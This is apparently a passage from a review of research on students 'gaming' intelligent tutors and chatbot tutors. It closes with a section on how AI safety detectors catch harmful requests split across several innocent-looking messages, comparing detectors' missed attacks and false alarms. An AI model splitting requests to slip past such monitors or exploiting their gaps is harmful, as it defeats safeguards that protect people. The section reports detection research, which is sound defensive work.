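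The evidence on trust has the same weakness. Koedinger and colleagues report that students generally disliked an animated agent that responded to suspected gaming if it had responded to them. Presumably some of them had been gaming and disliked being caught. In a pilot of the Help Tutor, four students said afterwards that they welcomed advice on using help, but they seemed to like it less when it told them to act differently in the middle of their work. Some researchers fear that false alarms could make students distrust the tutor and then actually disengage. That is plausible, but neither finding tests it.

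There is better evidence that a teacher's impression matters. Koedinger and Aleven describe a project by Holstein, McLaren and Aleven in which teachers wore smart glasses that displayed live information from the tutor. The teachers spent more time with students whose pre-tests showed they had more to learn, and those students learned more as a result. Inaccurate information could presumably direct teachers' attention to the wrong students. If flags have a precision of 15%, a teacher who visits ten flagged students would find only one or two who had been gaming in the flagged clip. The other visits might still be useful, since some of those students may be struggling. But a teacher who expects laziness may reprimand a student who needs an explanation.

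### What a miss costs

When a detector misses gaming, the student loses practice, though it is unclear how much this lowers test scores. A student who games habitually gives the detector more chances to catch it. If the detector has a 39% chance of missing each gaming clip, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all of five such clips is below 1%. A single miss therefore matters less when the problem is a habit, though the detector still has to distinguish the habit from a run of false alarms.

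Missed gaming can affect other students too. A tutor's model of student knowledge is trained on past logs, and gamed answers in those logs are misleading evidence of what students know. In *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) treated gaming as data poisoning, the computer security term for corrupting a model's training data. They added simulated gaming to 5%, 25% or 50% of the training data from ASSISTments and an algebra Cognitive Tutor. They then trained three kinds of knowledge model on the altered logs and tested them on students' unaltered data.

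The damage depended heavily on the kind of gaming:

| Simulated behaviour | What the researchers changed | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Turned correct answers into errors made in one second | −15.2% |
| Hint abuse | Added bursts of hint requests, often followed by a fast correct answer | −1.83% |
| Systematic guessing | Added quick wrong answers ending in a correct one | About 0 |

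A fall of 15.2% would take an AUC of 0.75 down to about 0.64, which is serious. But the simulation that produced this fall is the least like gaming as most detectors define it. A student who is gaming wants the right answer, whereas this simulation marked students' correct answers as wrong, which is closer to a student typing nonsense. The two simulations of familiar gaming habits, clicking through hints and trying one answer after another, did little damage on average.

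These results don't show that hint abuse and systematic guessing are harmless. The test measured how well the models predicted answers in data with no added gaming, so it mostly reflects the harm to other students. Liu and colleagues did not measure how far the models misjudged the students who gamed, and they list errors in mastery estimates as a question for later work. They warn that a tutor might credit a student who abuses hints with a skill the student lacks, and then set problems that are too hard. This risk should be lower in Cognitive Tutors that count a hint request on the first attempt as a failure to show the skill.

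On this evidence, missing one clip of ordinary gaming does fairly little harm, which is a reason to keep responses mild. The argument is weaker when a student games through a whole unit, because the lost practice adds up.

### Do some students get more false alarms than others?

None of the detector tests described so far gives separate false-alarm rates for boys and girls, students still learning English, or students with disabilities. Detectors certainly flag some groups more than others, as they did with weaker students on the algebra tutor's menu problems. Maier and Baker also cite a 2025 study by Baker, Richey and colleagues in which gaming the system statistically explained a link between gender and learning in a digital game.

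If one group of students gets twice as many flags as another, its members may game twice as often, or the detector may be wrong about them more often. To find out, researchers would need human labels for enough clips from each group. The GPT test had only 59 gaming clips across all students, too few to compare misses between several groups with any confidence. Comparing false alarms would be easier, because there were 991 non-gaming clips.

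A detector can flag honest work more often in one class than in another even if it uses no information about students' backgrounds. Suppose two classes each produce 1,000 clips, with 100 gaming clips in the first and 30 in the second. In both classes, the detector catches 60% of the gaming and half of its flags are correct. In the first class it raises 60 correct flags and 60 false ones, so it flags 6.7% of the 900 honest clips. In the second it raises 18 of each, so it flags 1.9% of the 970 honest clips. Honest work is more than three times as likely to be flagged in the first class because gaming is more common there.

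The school could instead require the same false-alarm rate in both classes. If the detector still caught 60% of the gaming in each, a flag would be less likely to be correct in the second class, where gaming was rare. A teacher who treated all flags alike would be too suspicious of students in that class.

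## What happened when tutors acted on suspected gaming?

Several responses have reduced gaming, or at least the behaviour that researchers counted as gaming. The evidence that students learned more as a result is much weaker. Some responses apply to every student and need no detector, while others target students whom a detector has flagged and so sometimes reach the wrong student.

### Making help slower

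By 2005, Cognitive Tutors in hundreds of schools paused before showing the bottom-out hint, in the hope that students would think first. In *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help*, Murray and VanLehn (2005) tested this idea with 60 students and a calculus tutor because they knew of no research that had. They asked 27 students to request help only if they really needed it and warned them of a "substantial delay". The tutor then made these students wait ten seconds for each requested hint. The other 33 got their hints at once.

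Students who faced the delay asked for help 7.4 times on average, compared with 22.8 for those who didn't, but they did not learn more overall. Among the 28 students with the lowest pre-test scores, those with the delay gained 4.9 points out of 28 and those without it gained 1.8. With only 14 students in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.099).

In both groups, students who asked for less help scored higher on the post-test, even after allowing for their pre-test scores. This correlation probably has more to do with which students ask for help than with any harm from asking, because the delay cut requests by two-thirds without a clear gain in learning.

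A few students also found a way around the delay. This tutor gave unrequested hints at random, about half the time when a student selected a new step or made an error. These students selected a step, cancelled it and selected it again until a hint appeared. This takes two tries on average, which is probably quicker than waiting ten seconds.

Later papers overstate this. Li, Zou and colleagues write in *A Multi-Pronged Redesign to Reduce Gaming the System* that the delay "simply led students to find an alternate strategy". But Murray and VanLehn reported only "a few instances" of that strategy, and it would not work in a tutor that gives hints only on request. A better objection to delays is that they also hold up students who use help sensibly, such as those who have no idea how to begin.

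### When students learn what the detector looks for

A gaming detector lets the tutor leave most of the class alone, but students may learn to fool it. In 2005, Baker and colleagues warned that such a detector would quickly become ineffective if the tutor's response gave students a reason to do so. Tricks for avoiding flags could spread from student to student, as ways of gaming the tutor already did.

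A rule with a fixed time limit would be easy to avoid. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, by Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, used a version of the 13 expert rules in which an entry counts as a guess if the student makes it within five seconds. One of the patterns is three different guesses in a row, with the first two wrong. A student trying the options on a drop-down menu could avoid this pattern by waiting six seconds before each one. The log would then appear to show less gaming, even though the student was still guessing.

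Baker and colleagues concluded that a tutor has to respond to gaming in a way that gives students an incentive to use the software properly. Their group tried this with an animated dog called Scooter.

### Scooter

*The Effects of an Interactive Software Agent on Student Affective Dynamics* (Rodrigo, Baker and colleagues, 2012) describes Scooter, a dog that appeared on the screen of the scatterplot lesson. While the detector found no gaming, Scooter looked happy and occasionally displayed an encouraging message. If the detector found gaming before the student had reached the answer, Scooter looked sad and then increasingly angry, and a message suggested working more carefully. If the student got the right answer by gaming, the tutor set extra exercises on the material the student had skipped.

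The exercises gave students a second chance to learn the material. They also changed the incentive, because gaming now led to more work instead of less. The designers wanted to change as little as possible for students who did not game, so those students worked through the ordinary lesson with a cheerful cartoon dog in the corner of the screen.

Baker, Corbett and colleagues reported the first trial in 2006, in *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System*. Observers saw 33% of students gaming in the ordinary lesson and 18% in the lesson with Scooter (p = 0.07). The drop is large, but a difference of that size would turn up by chance about one time in 14. The two groups did not differ in how much they learned overall.

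The researchers relied on observers because the detector's output was not a fair measure of its own success. If students had learned to wait a few seconds between guesses, the detector would have flagged less gaming, but an observer could still have seen them guessing. The extra exercises and messages also changed what students did next, so the logs no longer resembled the ones the researchers had used to train the detector.

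The students who received the most exercises gained 46 percentage points between the pre-test and the post-test, while heavy gamers without Scooter gained 20. This suggests that the exercises helped, but it is not a randomised comparison. Even if the two groups were alike at the start, the researchers picked out these students by their behaviour during the lesson, which Scooter may have affected.

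If Scooter's displeasure persuaded the least committed students to stop gaming early, they would have received few exercises and dropped out of the comparison, while similar students without Scooter would have kept gaming and stayed in it. The tutor also set exercises only when a gaming student reached the right answer, so a student who gave up halfway through a step would not have received any. Either effect could have left the Scooter group with students who were more persistent and might have learned more even without Scooter.

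The displays of anger had no measurable effect on learning. Students also tended to dislike Scooter if it had responded to them, and these were the students it was supposed to help most.

Later descriptions of the trial are often more favourable than its results. Vanacore and colleagues, for example, write that Scooter significantly reduced gaming and improved learning compared with a control group. In the trial, the reduction in gaming fell just short of statistical significance, and the better learning appeared only in the selected groups.

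### Scooter in the Philippines

Rodrigo and colleagues repeated the study with 126 students at a large public high school in Quezon City. The students used the same lesson for 80 minutes, about half of them with Scooter. Again there was no overall difference in learning between the two halves, and this time the students who received the most exercises did not gain the most. Those who received five or more gained 36 points, those who received two to four gained 52, and those who received none or one gained 31. The differences between these three groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

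Gaming was more common with Scooter (18.8%) than without it (12.0%). Many students told the researchers that they had gamed to get the exercises, which they saw as extra help with the material rather than a penalty. Unlike the American students, the students in this study generally liked Scooter, and those who received many exercises liked it no less than the others.

The size of the increase is uncertain. The paper gives a p-value of 0.05, but the standard deviations it reports imply a far more significant difference, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The students' explanation is still important because it shows they had a reason to attract flags, whereas Baker and colleagues had worried in 2005 that students would learn to avoid them. Attracting flags does little harm if the exercises teach the students something, but it means that a high number of flags no longer suggests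 a wish to avoid learning.

Scooter did not seem to upset the students either. Frustration appeared in 0.3% of observations with Scooter and 0.4% without, and boredom in about 6% of both. Most of the students were confused or concentrating, and neither state differed significantly between the groups.

### Showing the record to students and teachers

In ASSISTments, Walonoski tried showing students a chart of their own behaviour. It plotted every action from left to right as the lesson went on. Correct answers appeared in green near the top, hints in yellow, and wrong answers and bottom-out hints in red, with bottom-out hints lowest. A student who clicked through the hints and copied the answer would produce a row of yellow points, then a steep drop to red and a rise to green. If the student kept doing this, a teacher walking past could see the pattern.

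Walonoski hoped that students would game less if they knew a teacher might look. He compared this to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's prison design in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. The chart did not slow anyone down or accuse anyone of gaming. A long run of red could come from guessing or from honest confusion, but Walonoski pointed out that a teacher's visit would probably be appropriate either way.

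He also tried pop-up warnings. ASSISTments breaks problems into smaller questions, and the software counted those on which a student gave three wrong answers in a row. When the count reached three, a warning appeared at the student's next attempt. Students who opened the bottom-out hint on three questions got a similar warning about hints. The software lowered each count by one whenever the student finished a whole problem without repeating the behaviour.

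In classes with both the chart and the warnings, these rules triggered a warning about guessing for 31% of students and one about hints for 19%. In the previous school year, observers had seen only about 5% of students gaming. The observers watched each student only briefly and must have missed some gaming, but the rules could not distinguish guessing from struggling.

Students mostly ignored the warnings. After a warning about hints, students' next action was to ask for another hint 88% of the time. After a warning about guessing, it was to enter another answer 92% of the time, and more than half of those answers were wrong. The warnings appeared just as a student tried to get a hint or enter an answer, so some students may only have been finishing what they had started, but there is still little sign that the warnings changed anyone's mind.

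Walonoski tested the chart and the warnings together by switching them on in some classes and off in others. The scores below use the same counting rules that triggered the warnings, and they exclude sessions shorter than 20 minutes.

| Change | Students | Gaming score per day before | Gaming score per day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 70 | 3.62 | 0.80 |
| Switched on | 57 | 6.24 | 1.78 |

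Gaming fell sharply both in classes where the chart and warnings were switched on and in classes where they were switched off. It fell by more points where they were switched on (p = 0.08), which Walonoski took as a sign that they worked. But it fell by a slightly larger percentage where they were switched off (78% against 71%), because those classes had started from a lower score. Something else probably caused most of the fall in both groups, such as the shorter time students spent on the tutor after the change. The classes were also not well matched, since some teachers had asked to have the chart.

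The teachers' requests are a better argument for the chart than the gaming scores are. Teachers found the chart useful for deciding whom to help, and they could point to an unusual part of it and ask the student what had happened there.

### Games and delayed help

Vanacore and colleagues wanted to know whether students who game an ordinary tutor would learn more from different software. They couldn't simply compare the students who gamed in each version, because gaming depends on the software. They had to address this problem, which had also made Scooter's best result hard to interpret.

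The data came from a randomised trial in which 1,976 seventh-grade students each used one of four programs for nine half-hour sessions. Two were versions of ASSISTments, one with immediate hints and feedback and the other with all hints and feedback held back until the end of each problem set. The third was DragonBox, a game in which students free a dragon by getting its box alone on one side, which amounts to solving for x. The fourth was From Here to There!, in which students drag numbers and symbols to turn one expression into another.

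The researchers first applied the expert rules to the students who had immediate help. They then used a model to estimate how strongly each of these students tended to game, based on information from before the trial such as state test scores and mathematics anxiety. They used the same model to predict how much students in the other three groups would have gamed with immediate help. Because students were randomly assigned to programs, the researchers could compare students with similar tendencies across all four groups.

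For each program, the estimated effect on the post-test has the form:

effect = effect for an average student + (change in effect × tendency to game)

The tendency is on a log-odds scale, where 0 is average and a student at 1 has about 2.7 times the average odds of being flagged. For delayed help, the fitted formula is −0.10 + 0.10 × tendency. The table shows the three formulas' predictions relative to immediate help, in standard deviations of the post-test.

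| Tendency to game | Delayed help | DragonBox | From Here to There! |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (−1) | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Average (0) | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| High (1) | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.07 |

Delaying help probably harmed the average student. Any benefit would go only to students with a tendency to game above 1, about 5% of the sample. Of the two games, DragonBox probably helped students in general, with little evidence that its effect depended on their tendency to game, while From Here to There! seemed to suit students who rarely gamed. Vanacore and colleagues suggest that the second game's goals were more abstract and that students had to work out the scoring for themselves. Abstract hints and unclear starting points were associated with more gaming in the earlier comparison of algebra lessons.

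These effects are small, and under the model there is roughly a 10% chance that delayed help suits frequent gamers no better than other students. Any mistakes in the expert rules would also affect the estimates. Still, the trial is good evidence against assuming that an educational game will solve the problem of students gaming the system. An earlier study had found that one educational game's whole benefit came from reducing gaming, but the two games in this trial had different effects on the students most likely to game the system, despite sharing many features.

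Vanacore and colleagues suggest withholding immediate help only while a student is gaming. Most of the class would keep immediate help, but the tutor would need a detector to identify gaming, and a false alarm could take hints away from a student who was stuck.

### Changing the lesson or the hints

According to LearnLab, Baker planned to rebuild a heavily gamed algebra lesson rather than detect gaming and respond to it, because that takes a lot of work. He hoped that students would game less without noticing that anything had changed. He recognized that adding interesting text to the problems might reduce gaming but make it harder for students to apply what they learned to new situations.

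Li and colleagues report the results of a more visible redesign of Kupei, a Chinese platform for after-school learning. Some students had been entering random answers until questions repeated, then using the answers they had seen. Others opened a set of questions, left to find the answers, and came back within ten minutes to type them in. The new version limited how often students could practise a concept in one day and made them wait 36 hours once they reached the limit. It warned them before their last attempt of the day and required those who answered too quickly and did badly to watch a video or read notes.

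The researchers compared the 15 days before the redesign with the 15 days after it. One way of gaming, leaving to look up answers, became much less common, falling on their measure of frequency from 0.085 to 0.031 in mathematics and from 0.045 to 0.026 in English. The other, memorising answers, fell only slightly, and the decrease was not statistically significant in either subject.

Students also got more answers right. In mathematics, the share of correct answers in the first set of questions on a concept rose from 60% to 66%. But no group kept the old version, so the rise may have come from students reaching easier topics. They also spent less time on each question in that first set, which fits this explanation. On the second set, the average time per mathematics question rose from 80 to 117 seconds, and students who had never gamed slowed down about as much as those who had.

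*Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues, 2020) describes a logic tutor that predicts whether a student needs help, for whatever reason, rather than whether the student is gaming. The tutor judges each step by how long the student took and how much the step advanced the proof. It treats a single quick, unhelpful step as a reasonable guess and doesn't respond. If the student immediately makes another, the tutor treats the student as needing help.

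A gaming detector might well flag the same run of quick steps. Here, the tutor uses earlier behaviour to predict trouble and gives a hint before the student starts the next step. Because students sometimes game a tutor to get hints they haven't asked for, the hint gives only part of the step and leaves the rest to them.

In a controlled study, students who received these hints later wrote shorter proofs in less time than students who could only ask for hints. This is better evidence of learning than the Scooter trials produced, but the students were in university discrete mathematics courses, and the study doesn't show that the hints reduced gaming.

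### What each response costs an honest student

Under the threshold rule, a tutor can act on doubtful flags if a mistake does little harm. Some responses that need no flag do substantial harm by this standard, because they burden the whole class.

| Response | Who receives it | Cost to a student who is not gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-second delay | Everyone | A short wait for every hint |
| Help only after the problem set | Everyone | Probably less learning for the average student |
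| Daily limit on practice | Everyone | A wait of 36 hours, even for a student who is trying hard |
| On-screen chart | Everyone | Little, unless a teacher misreads it |
| Angry dog or pop-up warning | Flagged students | An undeserved reprimand |
| Extra exercises | Flagged students | A few minutes of practice |
| Partial hint | Students predicted to need help | A hint the student could have done without |

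Extra exercises and partial hints look like the best choices when the detector is often wrong. Rodrigo and colleagues call Scooter's exercises "fail-soft" for this reason. A student who already knows the skill can finish them quickly, and a student who doesn't know it probably needs the practice. In the Philippine study, students received an average of four exercises in 80 minutes. If a student who knew the material spent 30 seconds on each, four exercises assigned by mistake would take two minutes.

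This argument is plausible, but the Scooter trials did not measure how wrongly flagged students fared. Unneeded hints may also do some harm. In an earlier version of the logic tutor, students who started with strong knowledge tended to do worse on the post-test if they used more unsolicited hints, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

Even if a tutor's response to a flag does little harm, somebody else can do more harm by using the same flag. Scooter was designed to set exercises and also to show teachers which students had recently been gaming. A teacher in Quezon City who gave lower marks for frequent gaming would have punished some students for seeking extra practice.

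## What changes when the tutor is a chatbot?

A student using an ordinary tutor can do little besides fill in a box, choose from a menu or ask for a hint. A chatbot accepts any message at any time, which removes most of the information that gaming detectors use.

When a student in the taxi problem enters 8 as the distance that $25 buys, the tutor logs a wrong answer to a known step. A detector can compare the student's time with the roughly 17 seconds other students take on that step. In a chat, the student might write "is it 8?" or "I got 8 but that seems too far". Software has to work out whether each message is a guess, an answer or a request for help, and which step it concerns. Timing is also hard to interpret, because a 40-second gap may include reading a long reply, working on paper and typing. Other students will rarely have received the same reply, so there is usually no normal time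 to compare it with.

Some researchers who test chatbot tutors still define gaming by clicks. Meng and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors*, created simulated students to test these tutors, including some meant to game. Their rules labelled a real ASSISTments session as gaming if the student gave a wrong answer in under two seconds, opened the bottom-out hint on a first attempt, or took at least three hints within five fairly quick steps. Two people then labelled 100 sessions and agreed on 84. The rules had flagged 21 of those 84 as gaming, but the people saw gaming in only nine. In seven of the others, the student kept failing at the same skill. A simulation based on these labels may therefore partly test how a chatbot treats students who are stuck.

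### Gaming in written explanations

Decimal Point, a mathematics game for middle-school students, falls between a tutor with buttons and an open chat. Its questions are fixed, but students explain their answers in their own words and can try again until the game accepts the explanation. Some students keep making small changes to their explanation instead of thinking about the question.

Zhang, Baker and McLaren (2025), in *LLM-Based Approaches for Detecting Gaming the System in Self-Explanation*, compared two ways of detecting this. Human coders labelled 1,465 clips, each containing all of one student's attempts at one question, and found gaming in about 130 of them (8.9%). The first method used sentence embeddings, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A small neural network then learned from the human labels which lists went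 with gaming. The second method gave GPT-4-turbo a written definition of gaming and asked for a 1 or a 0, much as Maier and Baker did with printed click logs. The published error counts imply these results:

| Method | Gaming clips caught | False alarms | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best embedding detector | 60 | 44 | 58% | 0.935 |
| Prompt without examples | 62 | 112 | 36% | 0.699 |
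| Prompt with examples | 82 | 169 | 33% | 0.754 |

The AUC column exaggerates the difference between GPT-4-turbo and the embedding detector, because GPT-4-turbo gave only a yes or no, while the embedding detector gave a graded score that could rank clips. Reducing the embedding detector's scores to yes or no as well lowers its AUC to about 0.71. Comparing false alarms is fairer. The embedding detector and GPT-4-turbo prompted without examples caught nearly the same number of gaming clips, but GPT-4-turbo raised two and a half times as many false alarms.

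GPT-4-turbo sometimes flagged students who merely mentioned hints in an explanation. When the prompt included examples, it also flagged students who repeated a sentence word for word. The coders counted neither behavior as gaming in this game. Both methods missed some students who alternated between very short answers such as "bigger" and "smaller".

The embedding detector had the advantage of training on answers from the same game, and the study did not test it in other software, where earlier gaming detectors have often failed. The link between its flags and learning is also uncertain. Students with more flags had improved less by a delayed post-test (r = −0.25), but the link with immediate post-test gains was weaker and could be due to chance (r = −0.12). The p-values suggest that this analysis covered only about 67 of the game's 212 students. Zhang, Pang and colleagues had built an earlier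 detector for the same game and, in *Leveraging Natural Language Processing to Detect Gaming the System in Open-ended Questions*, reported no link between the gaming it detected and learning gains in a larger group.

### A score for resisting guidance

In an open chat, even the question isn't fixed. Kobler and colleagues analysed 12,650 messages in 500 conversations between university students and five chatbots in four courses. Four were optional. Two of these taught biochemistry and molecular biology by asking questions, one gave medical-science students practice on past exam questions, and one helped data-science students reflect on their progress. The fifth chatbot, StudyChat, was a general-purpose assistant that students in an artificial-intelligence course could use for all their assignments.

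The researchers proposed six measures of how students use a chatbot. The closest to a gaming detector is a score for resistance to guidance. A language model first picks out the chatbot's guiding messages, such as hints and leading questions. It then classifies the student's response to each one. An accepting student engages with the guidance, a resisting student asks for the answer or shows frustration, and a bypassing student avoids the guidance without openly rejecting it. A mixed response does some of both. The score is:

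resistance = (1 × resisting + 0.5 × bypassing + 0.25 × mixed) ÷ guiding messages

Suppose a chatbot asks ten guiding questions about the taxi problem. The student answers six, ignores two, gives one mixed response and once asks outright for the answer. Each ignored question counts 0.5, the mixed response 0.25 and the request for the answer 1, so the score is 2.25 ÷ 10, or about 0.23. Another student might ignore four questions because she has already solved those steps, and she would score 0.20. The weights come from the researchers' teaching experience, not from data on which responses harm learning.

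Average resistance was 0.227 for the optional tools and 0.223 for StudyChat, and Kobler and colleagues conclude that students avoid guidance regardless of the system. But StudyChat offered very little guidance. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) classified 14,637 of StudyChat's replies and found that 55.2% gave a complete solution, 40.3% gave an explanation, and only 2.3% gave a hint or asked the student to reason. StudyChat's resistance score must therefore be based on either few guiding messages or a looser definition of guidance.

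Kobler and colleagues also report that 49.0% of students ignored guidance, 20.8% rephrased their request and 18.3% asked directly for the answer. These figures are probably shares of only the responses that resisted or bypassed guidance, which would mean that most responses accepted the guidance at least in part. They can't be shares of all responses, because the formula would then give an average of about 0.53.

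### Single turns or whole conversations

GPT-5 scored the conversations in two ways. It judged each exchange separately, and software combined the results. It also judged each conversation as a whole. The table shows how strongly each set of scores correlated with human ratings of 248 conversations.

| Measure | Turn by turn | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to guidance | 0.67 | 0.49 |
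| Learning orientation | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Conversational engagement | 0.59 | 0.46 |

Learning orientation is the share of a student's messages that explore the subject instead of seeking a solution, weighted by GPT-5's confidence in each judgement. One student asked how to convert glycerol into glucose, then asked for sample exam questions. GPT-5 classed the first message as exploratory with a confidence of 0.66 and the second as answer-seeking with a confidence of 0.86, so the score is 0.66 ÷ (0.66 + 0.86), or 0.43. Many teachers would consider practice questions a good way to study, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a student is avoiding work.

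Combining GPT-5's judgements of individual turns came closer to the human judges' overall impressions than having it judge the whole conversation at once. One likely reason is that errors in separate judgements partly cancel out. Another is that, when judging a whole conversation, the model had to find every guiding message, classify every response and count them all in one step. These results don't show that GPT-5 was right about individual turns, because the human judges rated only whole conversations.

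The prompts also defined the measures differently. A student who ignores guidance counts as bypassing in the turn-by-turn version but as resisting in the whole-conversation version. Ignoring four of ten guiding questions therefore gives a score of 0.20 in one and 0.40 in the other. The whole-conversation version also measures learning orientation by counting topics instead of messages. Suppose a student sends eight exploratory messages about one topic and asks for a quick answer on each of two others. With equal confidence throughout, the score is 0.80 by messages but 0.33 by topics. Turn-by-turn scoring might lose some of its advantage if the definitions matched.

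Averaging message scores works for detecting resistance because a student's resistance usually shows in a single reply. But it can miss an aim that appears only when several messages are read together, the kind of aim that conversation-level safety detectors for AI assistants look for. Each of the three messages in the sick-note conversation could get a low suspicion score, so their average would be low too. Kobler and colleagues did not test anything like this.

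Their measure of whether a student was working through an assignment does depend on the whole conversation, and GPT-5 did poorly on it (r = 0.31). In the exam-practice tool, automated scoring flagged 72% of conversations as assignment-related, while human judges identified only 7%. Even if the flags included every real case, only about one in ten would be correct. A simpler detector based on phrases such as "Question 1" matched the human ratings exactly 82% of the time, but always giving the lowest rating would have matched them 81% of the time.

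A model can also score each turn using the earlier conversation as context. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini this way because a message's meaning can depend on what came before. Two people reviewed its scores for 282 conversations and agreed with 79% of them on average, though seeing the scores first may have made them more likely to agree. Neagu and colleagues also averaged the scores across turns, so one revealing message in a long conversation would have had little effect on the final score.

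### Optional tool or part of the course

Students used the optional tools mostly around exams. One of the question-based chatbots had 59.7% of its semester's use in a single exam week. StudyChat, which students used for regular assignments, had no such peak. But GPT-5 classed 92% of StudyChat conversations as answer-seeking and only 2% as exploratory, compared with 66.5% and 15.5% for the optional tools.

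Kobler and colleagues conclude that the setting predicts how students use a chatbot better than the chatbot's design or the students' preferences do. The data can't establish this, because only one of the five chatbots was part of regular coursework, and it differed from the others in several ways. McNichols, Ikram and Lan, who describe the coursework chatbot in *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025), gave it only the default instruction to be a helpful assistant and encouraged students to use it however they liked, because they wanted to record how students use ordinary consumer chatbots. The course was also about programming, and students may need different help with programming than with revising biochemistry.

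Some differences among the optional tools were larger than the difference between the settings. The exam-practice tool had an average learning orientation of 0.13, slightly below StudyChat's 0.15, while the other three scored between 0.33 and 0.38. Kobler and colleagues point out that one would expect a low score from a tool meant for self-testing.

The same course used the two question-based chatbots one after the other. Average resistance was 0.16 with the first, which gave answers fairly readily, and 0.33 with the second, which was stricter about withholding them. The stricter design may not explain the whole increase, because students used the second chatbot later in the semester, when they were probably more tired and closer to exams. Still, resistance doubled from one optional tool to the other, though it hardly differed between the optional tools taken together and StudyChat.

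The sample also excluded conversations with fewer than four messages. A student who asks one question, gets the answer and leaves would not appear in it, so the study may understate how common quick requests for answers are in both settings.

### Is asking for the answer gaming?

The usual definition of gaming assumes that the software has an intended use that a student can get around. In a Cognitive Tutor, the bottom-out hint comes after other hints that the designers wanted students to read. StudyChat had no such sequence, its designers had invited any kind of use, and most of its replies contained a full solution. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025) compares language models' typically complete explanations to bottom-out hints. A student who asks StudyChat for an answer and gets one may have avoided thinking, but has not exploited a loophole.

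The same paper uses an older distinction that fits chatbots better. Instrumental help-seeking means asking for just enough help to continue alone, and executive help-seeking means getting someone else to do the task. A chat log often can't show which of these a student is doing, for the same reason that a click on the bottom-out hint can't.

Neagu and colleagues measured how far students follow a chatbot's lead in more than 9,000 chats, on a scale from −1 (the student sets the direction) to 1 (the student follows). Four collections of tutoring dialogues used to evaluate chatbots, many of them with simulated students, averaged from 0.59 to 0.80. Chats with two real chatbots that had no instructions to guide students averaged close to zero. Chats with three chatbots that had such instructions averaged from 0.30 to 0.68, and the highest average came from a set of conversations chosen to show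 effective use. Across those three chatbots, more guidance was only weakly associated with more following (a rank correlation of about 0.35).

Some students received low scores for behavior that showed good learning. In one example from Neagu and colleagues, a chatbot asked a student to write down the quadratic formula, and the student scored −0.5 for asking whether another valid method would work. Another student scored −1 for responding to a full solution with their own working, perhaps to check it. A detector that treated every departure from the chatbot's plan as gaming would flag both students.

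Asking for the answer is closer to gaming when the chatbot is meant to guide. But even the stricter of the two question-based chatbots had instructions to explain the answer to a student who was still stuck after hints. A student who asks for the answer at that point may just be honestly saying that they are stuck.

The evidence on whether such requests harm learning is mixed. In the StudyChat course, Lee and colleagues found that adding the average amount of help in the replies to students' earlier results and the kinds of messages they sent explained only one or two more percentage points of the variation in exam scores. None of the improvements was statistically significant, but nearly all the replies gave a lot of help, so there was little variation to study. McNichols and colleagues found that students in the same course who asked about concepts or got help with code tended to do better,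 while those who had the chatbot write their reports did worse on exams. Requests for code can be as direct as requests for a report, so directness alone doesn't separate the two groups.

*Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati, 2026) reports on 68 students in a course on reading and criticising research papers. Among students who used language models, those who used them for more than half of their assignments scored lower on midterm exams. Students who supplied their own ideas or drafts tended to score higher than those who left most of the work to the model, although this gap narrowed during the term. Weaker students may have relied on the models more from the start, so the models may not have caused the difference. It was also hard to categorise what students said they had asked the models for. Two researchers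 at first agreed no more often than chance would predict, and they had to revise the categories and settle the remaining cases by discussion.

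## How do AI assistants look for harmful intent across several turns?

Developers have tried three ways to catch a harmful request that a user has spread over several innocent-looking messages. They have scored each message separately and kept the worst score, assessed the whole conversation at once, and updated a risk score as the conversation goes on. All three methods can catch many staged attacks, but their false-alarm rates vary enormously depending on which innocent conversations are used to test them.

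### One message at a time or the whole conversation

In the sick-note conversation, a man tries to get a forged note through three innocent-looking requests. Suppose a detector checks each message separately, gives them suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and flags anything above 0.5. It flags none of them, so the man gets his note. A detector that reads the messages together is more likely to catch him, because the three requests combined produce a finished sick note for a particular day.

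Keeping the worst score also penalises innocent people who talk for a long time. If each harmless message has a 1% chance of triggering a flag, and the chances are independent, a conversation of 20 harmless messages has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once.

In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 2,400 conversations, a little under half of which were attacks. Their detector, BAGEL, averages the scores of several small classifiers, each trained on a different collection of single-message attacks. They also tested OpenAI's moderation service and Google's ShieldGemma.

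| Detector | Attacks missed, by message | Attacks missed, whole conversation | False alarms, by message | False alarms, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, 5 classifiers | 5% | 11% | 89% | 75% |
| BAGEL, 9 classifiers | 18% | 16% | 60% | 51% |
| OpenAI moderation | 71% | 89% | 24% | 6% |
| ShieldGemma | 78% | 84% | 20% | 10% |

Scoring message by message raised every detector's false-alarm rate and usually caught more attacks. None of these results would be good enough for a public assistant, because BAGEL flagged at least half of the innocent conversations and the other two detectors missed most of the attacks. BAGEL also had to cut long conversations to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so it sometimes judged a whole conversation from only part of it.

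F1, the usual summary score, can hide failures like these. It combines precision with the share of attacks caught. BAGEL with five classifiers had an F1 of 0.660 on whole conversations, but the published rates imply that flagging every conversation would have scored about 0.65.

A detector can also score each new message together with the user's earlier ones. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested this on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around an assistant's safeguards. Adding the history cut false alarms from 51% to 22% and missed attacks from 6% to 4%. The percentages imply only 82 innocent conversations, with false alarms falling from 42 to 18.

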